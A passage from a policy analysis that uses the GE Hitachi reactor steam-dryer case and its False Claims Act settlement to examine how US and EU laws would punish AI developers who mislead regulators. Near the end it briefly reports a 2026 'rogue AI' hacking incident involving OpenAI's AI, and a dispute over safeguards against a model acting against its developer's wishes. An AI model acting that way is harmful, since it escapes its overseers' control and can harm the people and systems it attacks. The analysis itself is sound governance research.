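The plant reached its new power level, but with less margin than GEH had predicted. The following August, Entergy licensing manager Bryan Ford reproduced the NRC's questions and Entergy's answers in a letter, *Responses to NRC Requests for Additional Information Pertaining to the Final Report* (Ford, 2013). In it, the NRC staff observed that the margin had "significantly dropped" from the design analysis. The public version leaves blank both stress ratios and most of the explanation for the drop.

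The factor of 2 on stress leaves room for a shortfall of this kind. If a dryer only just met the required ratio of 2, and the stress at its worst weld were 30 percent higher than calculated, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The stress would still be below the fatigue limit, which it reaches at a ratio of 1. With no extra factor, the same error would put the weld over the limit.

The measurements were also incomplete, because two pressure sensors had failed by the time the plant reached full power. NRC staff noticed that predicted and measured pressures compared differently at full power than they had before, and asked why. They also asked whether the calculated errors would have been larger or smaller if every sensor had been working.

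On 12 April 2013 Entergy told the NRC that GEH had found another mistake, a discrepancy in the acoustic model used for the new benchmark. Ford reported that the corrected analysis raised the stress ratio slightly, which means the error had made the dryer look a little worse than it was. But GEH had made the error in a reanalysis it prepared while the NRC was paying close attention to this kind of mistake.

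GEH said in a statement after the settlement that its PBLE method had been "successfully utilized" in 2012 to raise the power of one of the world's largest boiling-water reactors, evidently Grand Gulf.

### What the NRC required for the ESBWR

GEH withdrew its original reports on the ESBWR dryer, and the NRC withdrew its approvals of them. The replacement reports took the bias and uncertainty from the Grand Gulf measurements instead of the old benchmark. The NRC also proposed to give the revised method Tier 2* status, which means a plant owner needs the agency's approval to change it.

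GE Hitachi (GEH) wrote the minimum stress ratio of 2 into the acceptance test for the finished dryer. According to Krupa, the NRC had already recommended the same factor for Grand Gulf because GEH had submitted benchmarking from only one plant for the pressures and one for the structural model. The factor was therefore a general allowance for limited evidence rather than a figure based on the size of the errors found in December 2011.

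The largest practical change was to the sensors. Under the old plan only the first ESBWR would have a fully instrumented dryer. Under the new one every ESBWR dryer counts as a prototype and carries sensors of its own. An operator starting up a new plant must go through the following stages:

1. At about 75 percent power, the operator records pressures, strains and accelerations on the dryer and compares them with limits set beforehand.
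2. Engineers use the pressures to predict the strains and accelerations. If any measurement exceeds the corrected prediction, they must either increase the correction or work out what the shortfall means for the dryer's fatigue life.
3. They recalculate the peak stress, update the limits, and project the readings for the next stage and for full power.
4. The operator raises power in steps of no more than 5 percent. If a resonance appears and the readings pass a set level, the increase stops until engineers have assessed whether the dryer can continue.
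5. At full power, engineers calculate the peak stress again, and the final stress results are due within 90 days. The operator inspects the dryer during each of the first two refueling shutdowns.

The small steps limit how far the load can grow between checks. The pressure from turbulence rises with the square of the steam's speed. If that speed is proportional to power, going straight from 75 to 100 percent power would raise this pressure by 78 percent, while the last step, from 95 to 100 percent, raises it by 11 percent. Resonance can build up much faster, so the operator has to watch for it separately.

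This arrangement relies less on the designer's prediction being right. An error in the benchmark can still lead to a badly designed dryer, but the operator should discover the problem from the readings at partial power, before the dryer has spent long at full load.

### Whether the regulator or the whistleblower came first

World Nuclear News blamed the lawsuit for the delay to certification. Power Magazine's *GE Hitachi, Feds Reach Settlement in False Claims ESBWR Lawsuit* predicted that the lawsuit would hold up the final rule, although the same article quoted the NRC as saying it had identified concerns in late 2011. Nuclear Engineering International (2014) quoted the NRC as saying that a request for supporting information in the Grand Gulf review had revealed errors in "the information we were initially given".

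The dates support the NRC's account. The lawsuit's case number, 7:12-cv-009, shows that LeRay Dandy filed it in 2012. It was the ninth case in its series that year, so the filing was probably in January. NRC staff had already raised the issues with the nozzle area in September and the mesh in December, so the lawsuit can't have prompted either finding.

The timing also suggests that the visit of 7 December led to the hold. In mid-November the agency still expected to finish the rule in January. The visit took place between that forecast and the hold, and it gave the staff sufficient reason to stop. The lawsuit may have added to the delay afterwards, but GEH was still answering technical questions in December 2013, which would explain most of the two-year delay even without the lawsuit.

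Dandy may still have raised the problem first, because a person can complain to an employer, a regulator or an inspector general long before going to court. According to the Department of Justice, the inspectors general of the NRC and the Energy Department both worked on the case. A dated record of their first contact with Dandy could settle the question. Without one, a tip may have guided the NRC's questions in autumn 2011, but it is equally possible that the two inquiries began independently.

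On 10 May 2012, after the hold, the NRC began a separate investigation into an allegation that GEH had retaliated against a senior engineer for raising safety concerns. The investigators did not substantiate the allegation, and the synopsis released with a letter from Franovich (2013), an NRC official, does not name the engineer. This investigation does not help establish the dates.

### Which check caught which fault

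| Check | What it caught | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| LMS's own review, 2008 | Small differences in geometry | LMS approved the model |
| NRC audit of the ESBWR, August 2009 | No commitment to frequency-specific corrections | No public finding on the mesh |
| NRC audit for Grand Gulf, September 2011 | Wrong nozzle area; no benchmark of pressure differences | The ESBWR rule stayed on schedule |
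| NRC visit to GEH, December 2011 | Oversized elements, coarse nozzle regions, mismatched models | Size of the effect on stress unknown |
| NRC inspection, April 2012 | Software validation for fuel racks, dryer welds, unkept commitment on audits | No violation over the dryer benchmark |
| Sensors at Grand Gulf, 2012 | Less margin than predicted | Two pressure sensors failed |
| GEH's own work, reported April 2013 | Discrepancy in the new acoustic model | |

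The NRC's most productive check took place when its staff could examine the benchmark model directly and had a specific reason to doubt it, because a second customer had brought the same method back for review. Neither condition was part of the normal certification process, which had ended with an approval in March 2011.

These checks could establish that the model was wrong, but not whether anyone at GEH had knowingly hidden the error. The 2008 review can support either side. It shows that people working for GEH had noticed differences between the model and the plant years before the NRC objected. They recorded the differences, judged them too small to matter and kept the file, which GEH later gave to the NRC.

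## How the False Claims Act applied, and when it would reach an AI developer

The False Claims Act protects federal money, so lying to a regulator violates it only if the lie helps someone obtain a payment from the United States. Dandy's lawsuit therefore depended on the Energy Department's funding of the ESBWR. An AI developer that misled its regulator might receive no federal money, in which case the Act would not apply, even if the deception was deliberate.

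Judge Branch set out the Act's main provisions in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), an appeals-court opinion available from Law.co. One provision makes a person liable for knowingly presenting a false claim for payment. Another covers anyone who knowingly uses a false record or statement that is "material to" such a claim. The second provision fits the dryer case best, and it requires a plaintiff to prove a claim for federal money, a falsehood, knowledge, and materiality.

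### The federal money

The government contended that GEH had knowingly made false, incomplete or inaccurate statements about its compliance with NRC rules when it used PBLE to evaluate the dryer. The false claims were GEH's requests that the Energy Department pay for work on the dryer between January 2007 and May 2012. GEH had therefore allegedly misled mainly the NRC about safety, while the Energy Department bore the financial loss.

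The Energy Department funded the work because it wanted new reactors to get through licensing. Dominion Virginia Power (2010), a utility in the same program, listed NRC certification of the ESBWR among the objectives of its federally funded project. In April 2007 the department moved the design and certification work into a separate agreement with GEH. If the department was paying for an analysis that would satisfy the NRC, an analysis that GEH knew to be flawed was worth less than the one the department was paying for.

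Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry*, from a group that tracks public subsidies to companies, lists an award of $130,626,093 for ESBWR licensing. The group has a second entry of $3,634,952 for the same purpose. The department committed these sums but may have finally paid different amounts. The whole program, which also supported Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, received more than $725 million, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023).

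### Falsity and knowledge

A prediction that turns out wrong is not necessarily a false statement. GEH's alleged falsehoods were about the work behind the prediction, such as its claim that it had verified its modeling with reliable data. The faults that NRC staff found in December 2011 would have helped prove such statements false. GEH could have replied with Krupa's account, in which a company report had given the mesh sizes and the staff had discussed them. A statement is harder to call false, or its author dishonest, if the author disclosed the problem to the agency.

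The Act's definition of knowledge includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A plaintiff does not have to prove specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed. Pharmacy chains had allegedly reported their higher list prices to government health programs as their "usual and customary" prices, although many customers paid less. A lower court had ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because a company that believed its claim was false can't defend itself with an interpretation its lawyers found later.

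The 2008 review of the Quad Cities model is therefore important. If the people who approved the model sincerely thought its differences from the plant were too small to matter, their belief would help GEH even if it was wrong, unless they had been reckless. But if someone thought the differences were serious and the company still told the NRC that the benchmark was sound, an expert's later opinion that the model was acceptable would be a poor defense.

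### Materiality and the regulator's continued approval

A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence a payment, or is capable of influencing one. The Supreme Court called this a demanding standard in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic where staff lacked the qualifications required by Medicaid, a public health insurance program. The Court held that a clinic could commit fraud by billing for treatment without disclosing such violations. But the government can't make a requirement material just by labeling it a condition of payment. The Court added that if the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

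Defendants similarly argue that if a regulator learns of an alleged lie and leaves its approval in place, the lie can't have made any difference. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a version of this argument in *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016). A former salesman alleged that a company had misled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval for a liquid used to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain. The FDA had known of the allegations for years and had not withdrawn its approval. The court reasoned that the alleged lies could have caused the government's payments only if they had caused the approval. It also did not want a jury to undo an approval that the expert agency had left in place.

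The Ninth Circuit took a different view in *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017). Two former employees alleged that Gilead had put an ingredient from an unapproved Chinese factory into its HIV drugs, and had later used false test data to get the factory approved. The court let the case proceed even though Gilead had allegedly lied to the FDA, while other government programs had paid for the drugs. It reasoned that Gilead should not be able to defend against a fraud claim by pointing to an approval it had obtained by fraud. It added that the FDA might keep a drug on the market for reasons unrelated to whether the government had been cheated, and that Gilead had stopped using the factory by the time of some of the payments.

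These decisions can be partly reconciled. A regulator's inaction is good evidence that a false statement was immaterial when the regulator has had the full facts for years and could easily have acted. It is weaker evidence when the regulator had only an allegation, or when withdrawing the product would have hurt the people who depended on it. Other judges have also hesitated to treat continued payment as decisive. ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal* reported that two Third Circuit judges, hearing an appeal by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Janssen, noted that materiality is a matter for the jury and questioned the company's reliance on continued reimbursement.

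GEH would have had trouble arguing from continued approval, because the NRC had put the certification on hold. Power Magazine quoted the agency saying the dryer concerns had "called into question certain conclusions" of its safety review. The certificate the NRC granted in 2014 was based on replacement reports, so it does not show that the faults in the original reports were harmless.

The Energy Department's conduct is less clear. The claims in the settlement run to May 2012, four months after the NRC's letter to GEH. If the department knew about the errors by then and kept paying, GEH could have cited those payments as evidence that the errors did not matter to the department. The government could have answered that knowing about the errors is different from knowing that GEH had concealed them. The parties settled more than two years before *Escobar* strengthened this defense.

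### Sealed filing and the government's control of the case

A relator files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, which has at least sixty days to investigate and can ask the court for more time. If the government then intervenes, it takes main responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator can continue alone. The government took much longer than sixty days to resolve Dandy's case, which began in 2012. The settlement reached the court on 2 December 2013.

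The government can also decline a case at first and intervene later to end it. Judges must then allow the dismissal in all but the most exceptional circumstances. This happened to Brook Jackson, who worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Jackson alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that this made the claims for payment false when the government later bought the vaccine. The government argued that her allegations lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the case would burden its agencies with demands for evidence. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026). The judges asked whether the lower court had acted within its discretion, so they did not have to decide whether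 the trial data were false.

Similarly, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in 2018 that it would seek to dismiss *Campie* if the case went back to the trial court, partly because of the demands on the FDA. A suit about a misled regulator is unusually likely to prompt such a move, because both sides will want the regulator's staff to testify about what they knew and why they acted as they did. An agency that had promoted the product, or come to depend on it, would have another reason to want the case to end. Dandy had the advantage of a cooperative regulator. Glenn Tracy, who ran the NRC's Office of New Reactors, said in the Justice Department's announcement that the agency supported the settlement.

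### Triple damages and the $2.7 million

A defendant who loses owes roughly

3D + nP

where D is the government's loss, n is the number of false claims and P is the penalty for each. The second term can be the larger one. A judge ordered Janssen to pay $360 million in triple damages and $1.28 billion in penalties over its marketing of HIV drugs, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The loss before tripling was therefore $120 million, while nearly 160,000 false claims at about $8,000 each produced the rest.

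GEH's $2.7 million settlement was about 2 percent of the $130.6 million award. That comparison makes the settlement look smaller than it was, because the award covered the licensing of a whole reactor and the government's case covered only the dryer. The parties published no breakdown of the settlement. If it was triple damages and nothing else, the government's loss was $900,000, or 0.7 percent of the award. If the Justice Department settled for about twice the loss, as it often does, the loss was $1.35 million, or 1 percent. The dryer could quite plausibly have accounted for around 1 percent of the cost of designing and licensing the ESBWR.

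Penalties would probably have added little. At the time, they ranged from $5,500 to $11,000 per claim. If GEH had sent one invoice a month for the 65 months in question, the penalties would have totaled between $360,000 and $715,000.

A court could in principle have chosen a much larger loss. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), the Second Circuit treated an entire federal research-training grant as the loss because the recipients had not provided the training they promised. Applying that approach to the entire ESBWR award would give triple damages of $392 million. That would have been hard to justify, since the Energy Department did get a reactor design and most of it had nothing to do with the dryer.

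### What the settlement established

GEH admitted nothing, and the government did not concede that its claims lacked a basis. The government gave up its civil claims for money over the dryer statements, including those for breach of contract and common-law fraud. It kept the right to prosecute GEH, to exclude it from federal contracts, and to take enforcement action through the NRC. GEH could not pass the payment or its legal costs on to the government through other contracts. The parties left Dandy's share of the money and any retaliation claim for later.

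No judge decided whether false statements to the NRC had made the bills sent to the Energy Department false. A lawyer suing an AI developer could cite the case as an example of the government pursuing this theory, but it would not bind any court. *Campie* would be more useful, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California.

The government had a simpler theory at Hanford, a contaminated nuclear site in Washington State where the Energy Department was paying for a plant to treat radioactive waste. The department was both the customer and the alleged victim, so the government did not have to connect a lie told to one agency with a payment by another. The contract with Bechtel and URS required materials, testing and services to meet nuclear quality standards. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Lawsuit Against Energy Department Contractors for Knowingly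 Mischarging Costs*, the contractors allegedly charged for meeting those standards when they had not, for example by billing for substandard pipes and tanks. They agreed in 2016 to pay $125 million, about 46 times as much as GEH.

The sums are not directly comparable, because the department had paid the Hanford contractors billions of dollars and part of the $125 million resolved separate allegations that Bechtel had used federal funds for lobbying. Three people who had worked on the project brought the case, and the government took over part of it. This settlement also involved no finding of liability.

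### Whether private suits are constitutional

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a healthcare fraud case, ruling that relators act as officers of the United States, whom only the president or another authorized official can appoint. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). It reasoned that an officer must hold a continuing position, while a relator's role lasts for one case, pays only if the case succeeds, and does not pass to a successor.

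Two other objections went back to the lower court: that the president has too little control over relators, and that only the executive branch may sue on the country's behalf. The Third and Fifth Circuits also have constitutional challenges before them, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Every appeals court to rule so far has upheld private suits, but three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts, and Morrison Foerster predicted in *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) that the issue would reach the Supreme Court. The government's power to dismiss private suits is probably the best answer to the objection about control, although that power also ended Jackson's case. If the Supreme Court struck down private suits, the Justice Department could still sue under the Act, but an employee like Dandy could no longer start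 a case.

### Four AI cases

Suppose a developer tests how well its model can carry out cyberattacks, and the model completes 30 of 100 tasks. A manager sees the result and believes it, but has the company report that the model completed only 5. The company then satisfies the knowledge element whenever it uses the false figure. Whether it satisfies the other elements depends on where it uses that figure.

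| Use of the false figure | Federal claim | Falsity | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a federal agency under a safety warranty | Holds | Holds if the warranty is specific | Usually holds |
| Federally funded research | Holds | Holds | Holds if the funding covered the tests |
| Report to a state regulator, no federal money | Fails | Holds | Fails, with no payment to influence |
| Public safety framework | Fails on its own | Depends on the wording | Weak unless a contract refers to the framework |

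The sale resembles Hanford. If the contract warrants that the model completes no more than 10 percent of the tasks in a named test, each invoice is a claim for a product that the company knows falls short. A warranty that the model is "safe and reliable" would be much harder to enforce, because people can honestly disagree about what it means. If the agency learned the true figure and still renewed the contract, the developer would rely on *Escobar*, and the relator would reply, as in *Campie*, that the agency had built its work around the model and could not stop using it immediately.

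In real cases, one manager would rarely have seen everything. The person who ran the test might not know what the contract promised, and the person who signed the invoice might never have seen the test. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a jury combine what different employees knew to find that the company knew its claim was false. A plaintiff would need to show that at least one person knew enough to recognize the claim was false, or recklessly avoided finding out.

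Damages could also be very small. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to each agency for $1 for a year. Three times the price of such a contract is $3, so almost all the liability would come from penalties and any harm the agency could prove.

Federally funded research is the closest match to the dryer case. If the Energy Department pays half the cost of the cyberattack tests and the developer sends the false result to a regulator, the developer's requests for payment are claims under the Act, and the department has paid for tests whose results the developer misreported. If the grant paid for more efficient data-center cooling instead, the false result would have no obvious connection to the money. The damages could range from the cost of one set of tests to three times the entire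 grant, as the ESBWR figures show.

The Act does not cover a false report to a state regulator if no federal money is involved, even if the manager's emails prove the lie. It does cover people who conceal a debt to the United States, but a relator would struggle to use that provision against a company that lied to avoid a state fine. The fine would be owed to the state, and courts have generally not treated a fine that nobody has yet imposed as a debt. California, New York and many other states have their own false claims laws, which mainly protect state and local funds. If no public money is involved, punishment for the lie has to come from the AI statute itself or some other law.

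The last case is a safety framework on the company's website, in which the developer reports the false figure and promises to hold back any model that scores above 10. The developer does not request payment by publishing it. If the developer also sells to federal agencies, a relator could argue that the framework helped to win those sales, but would need evidence that officials had relied on it or would have cared. The promise is also harder to challenge than the figure, which was false when reported, because a promise is fraudulent only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it.

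A contract could supply the missing connection by requiring the developer to certify that it follows its own framework. The Justice Department already uses the Act against contractors over their general conduct as well as their products. In 2025 it announced an initiative on civil-rights compliance, under which IBM agreed in April 2026 to pay about $17 million while denying liability, as Morrison Foerster reported. A false certification about an AI safety framework could support a similar claim if the relator could show that compliance mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

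## What AI developers must submit to regulators, and the penalties for false statements

The False Claims Act usually does not cover a company that lies to a state regulator and takes no federal money, so most of the punishment has to come from the AI laws themselves. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025. All four require developers to document how they handle severe risks, but none requires them to get approval before releasing a model.

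### California

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

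Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how it responds to that risk, and how it protects the model from theft. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of such risks.

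Companies publish most of this material on their websites. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these summaries every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. No official has to approve any of these documents.

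NRC staff could read the proprietary versions of GEH's reports. In California, a developer has no standing duty to send the state the unredacted text of the documents it publishes. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

Under the same law, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from its frontier models or its handling of those risks. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that neither rule applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the ...". Both conditions must be met, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected. Good faith alone would not have protected the engineers who approved the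 Quad Cities model in 2008 if they had been working under this law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the act forbids smaller developers to mislead the public but sets no fine for doing so. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that lawmakers weakened these provisions as the bill advanced by adding the good-faith exemption and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million.

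The case for such a light law is that nobody yet knows which safety practices to require. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defended SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. This is a reasonable start, but so far the disclosure duties are much more developed than the means of verification. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California would need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

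### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that National Law Review summarized barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the act. Lawmakers then brought the text closer to California's law. The final version bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

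The new rule does not mention omissions, which helps developers, but it also drops the word "knowingly", which had required the state to prove what someone at the company knew. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, for some companies, ownership. The safety evidence is in other documents, so the statement only slightly resembles a license application. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to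 the department within 72 hours. A new office there can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the duties may grow.

Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its treatment of false statements should therefore be much the same. The main addition is a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the penalties match New York's and that only the state attorney general can enforce them.

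These sums are small for the companies concerned. If a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year sent a state four false quarterly summaries, and a court counted each as a separate violation, it would owe at most $4 million in California. In New York or Illinois the maximum would be $10 million, made up of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three. That developer takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A public lie could also lead to suits under securities or consumer-protection law, where the liability may be larger, but those laws protect investors and customers, who may never see a summary sent privately to a state office.

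### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can demand.

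A code of practice published in July 2025 specifies documents that developers can submit to meet these duties. A developer that signs it gives the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. In some cases it may send an interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the reader can check the developer's summary against some raw material. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

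The AI Office receives these reports almost entirely unredacted, so its staff are in a position more like that of the NRC reviewers than that of California's officials. But a developer can release its model before the staff finish reading the reports, and the Commission can order changes or a withdrawal afterwards.

The Commission's fines are much larger, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. It has had the power to impose them since August 2026. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit is $1.5 billion. The grounds include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", which most clearly covers answers to the Commission's formal requests. Before it could fine a developer for leaving something out of a report sent under the code, the Commission might have to ask about the subject,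 or argue that the omission breached the underlying duty to assess risks.

### Silence and half-truths

The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 52.6, is stricter than any of these. It requires an applicant's information to be complete and accurate in all material respects, and the agency does not need to show that anyone meant to deceive it, although intent affects how severely it responds. An applicant that discovers information with significant implications for public safety must also report it without being asked, normally within two working days.

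Suppose the developer in the earlier example tested its model twice, and the model completed 5 of 100 cyberattack tasks with basic tools, then 30 with better ones. If the developer reports that the model can complete at most 5, the statement is false under all of these laws. If it reports only that "the model completed 5 of 100 tasks in our test", the statement is true but misleading, and the state laws should still cover it.

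The company could also leave cyberattacks out of its report altogether. A rule against misleading statements is hard to apply to that omission. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court made a similar distinction, holding that pure silence cannot violate a securities-fraud rule, though half-truths can. California could argue instead that the company had failed to publish a compliant report, since a large developer has to summarize its risk assessments. That argument works only if the cyberattack test was part of an assessment the law required the company to summarize. Under the NRC's standard, omitting the result would be a violation as long as the result was material.

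The general federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, could also apply. It punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully lies about a material fact, or conceals one by a "trick, scheme, or device", in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. Unlike the False Claims Act, the statute does not require a claim for money, so it could have applied to a deliberate lie to the NRC even if the Energy Department had paid nothing. For concealment, courts generally require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact.

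If an AI developer sent a false test result to California's Office of Emergency Services, that would not normally be a matter within federal jurisdiction. But if the developer voluntarily gave the same result to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, doing so could be a federal crime.

| Regime | What the developer writes or sends | Approval before release | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Omissions |
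|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public framework and transparency reports; incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state | No | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Half-truths; silence only if it leaves a required document incomplete |
| New York RAISE Act | Public framework and transparency reports; disclosure statement and incident reports to the state | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California; the final text dropped "omissions" |
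| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, plus outside audits from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice, documentation and incident reports; framework and model reports from signatories | No | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for "incomplete" information |
| NRC, 10 CFR 52.6 | Full design application and answers to staff questions | Yes | Civil penalties that can exceed $300,000 per violation per day | Yes |
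| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Nothing; it covers statements made in federal matters | Not applicable | Five years in prison, plus fines | Concealment, generally where there is a duty to disclose |

### A threshold that the developer measures

A reactor designer that wants certification must apply for it, whereas an AI developer first uses its own records to determine whether the law covers it. California's threshold is 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and reward. New York uses the same figure, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, and Illinois copied it too.

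Outsiders can only estimate the total. A common approximation for the first stage of training is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. As an illustration, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. An outsider who guessed 50 trillion tokens would get 1.2 × 10^26 and conclude that the law applied. The outsider might even be right for the wrong reason, because reinforcement learning equal to 5 percent of the first stage would take the true total over the line. Leading developers usually keep all of these numbers secret.

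On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had confirmed that the 10^26 figure included reinforcement learning, as California's count does.

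This probably does not take Anthropic outside the law. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and another commenter in the same thread noted that Kaplan's wording allowed for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. But the transparency-report duty applies only to new frontier models, so it does not cover a model below the threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk has the same limit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, ties the term to a developer's work on "a frontier model". A company that misled people about the dangers of a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore have a good argument that the state's rule on false statements did not apply.

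The rule might also not cover a false compute figure, since such a figure is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. If the true figure was above the threshold, the state could still sue the company for failing to publish the required documents. To prove the violation, the state would need the training records and a reason to ask for them. There is no sign that Kaplan's figure is wrong, but the state has no routine way to check it.

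California anticipated part of this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. It closed its call for public input at the start of June 2026, six months before Kaplan's statement.

Lowering the threshold would cover more models, but the figure would be no easier to check, and computing would still be only weakly connected to danger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A threshold based on capability would follow the risk more closely, but that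 index is Anthropic's own, so the regulator would still be relying on the company's measurements unless someone else ran the tests.

The EU relies less on a single compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

### An alleged breach, and an incident the law missed

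In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against OpenAI's wishes, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and said it had no evidence that this one could.

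The dispute was about the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written itself. A company that writes its own promises benefits from vague wording, because a vague promise is harder to break. It can also change them without anyone's consent under SB 53, which only requires a developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By contrast, under the NRC's proposal, a plant owner would need the NRC's approval to change GEH's revised dryer method.

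SB 53 did not cover a more serious event, a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The gap may exist because lawmakers had narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Under a similar rule, nuclear operators would have had to report a broken steam dryer only after it injured someone, and the NRC would have learned little from Quad Cities.

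### Bills that would require approval

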